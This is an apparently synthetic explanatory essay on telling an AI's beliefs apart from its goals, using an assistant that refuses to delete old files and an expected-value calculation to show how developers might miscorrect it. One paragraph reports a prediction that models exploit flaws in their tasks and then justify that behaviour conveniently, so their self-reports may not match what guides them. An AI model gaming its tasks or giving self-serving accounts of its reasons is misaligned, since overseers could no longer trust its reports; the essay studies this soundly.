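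Certainty doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Even after the AI tells the traveler that the earth is round, it still has to decide what respecting the old goal would mean. Similarly, the AI may remove our liking for sugar if it treats the liking as an outdated belief about nutrition, but will leave it alone if it treats it as a value. The liking carries information about our ancestors' environment, but that doesn't settle whether it is a belief or a value.

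Taylor doubts that existing human values can be extended to a superintelligence at all, and prefers to limit changes in values as people become modestly more intelligent. Dai wants humanity to keep its options open, because he can't rule out that a good method of extending its values exists. Comments on *On Goal-Models* suggest that a detailed goal-model might help people repair their values when something those values depend on turns out not to exist. People would have more to work with if their values included an account of how the parts fit together.

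Developers who want to correct an AI's false beliefs face the same problem. Suppose an assistant refuses to delete old files. On one description, it gives each file a 10% chance of being needed, and deleting a file gains 1 point if nobody needs it and loses 18 if somebody does. The expected result of deleting is 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 18 = −0.9. On another, it puts the chance at 50%, with a gain of 1.8 and a loss of 3.6, and the expected result is also −0.9.

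If the true chance is 10%, the assistant's estimate is already accurate under the first description. Developers who accept the second will think the assistant overestimates the risk. Using 10% instead, they will calculate that deleting a file is worth 0.9 · 1.8 − 0.1 · 3.6 = 1.26, and may train the assistant to delete files. If the first description was right, this training will have made the assistant less cautious, even though the developers thought they were correcting a factual error.

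Developers could instead show the assistant a log in which 10% of old files turned out to be needed. An assistant that had overestimated the risk should start deleting files, while one that was just cautious should not. This test assumes that the assistant expects the next file to be like those in the log. Without that assumption, developers could still explain a refusal by saying that the assistant thinks the next file is different.

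An AI's own account of its beliefs may not help much in separating them from its goals. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* predicts that language models will develop whatever behavior their training rewards and then justify it however is convenient. A model trained to exploit flaws in its tasks might talk like a security consultant on one occasion and a malicious hacker on another. The commenter also expects a model trained to profess an ideology to act like the people who profess it, rather than pursue the ideology's stated aims. If so, developers could correct what a model says it believes without changing the states that guide its actions.

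Developers can look for the other effects that a change of belief should have. If they have corrected its belief about old files, the assistant should also give a lower estimate when asked how often such files are needed, and set aside less storage for recovering them. It should be as careful as before with files it knows somebody needs.
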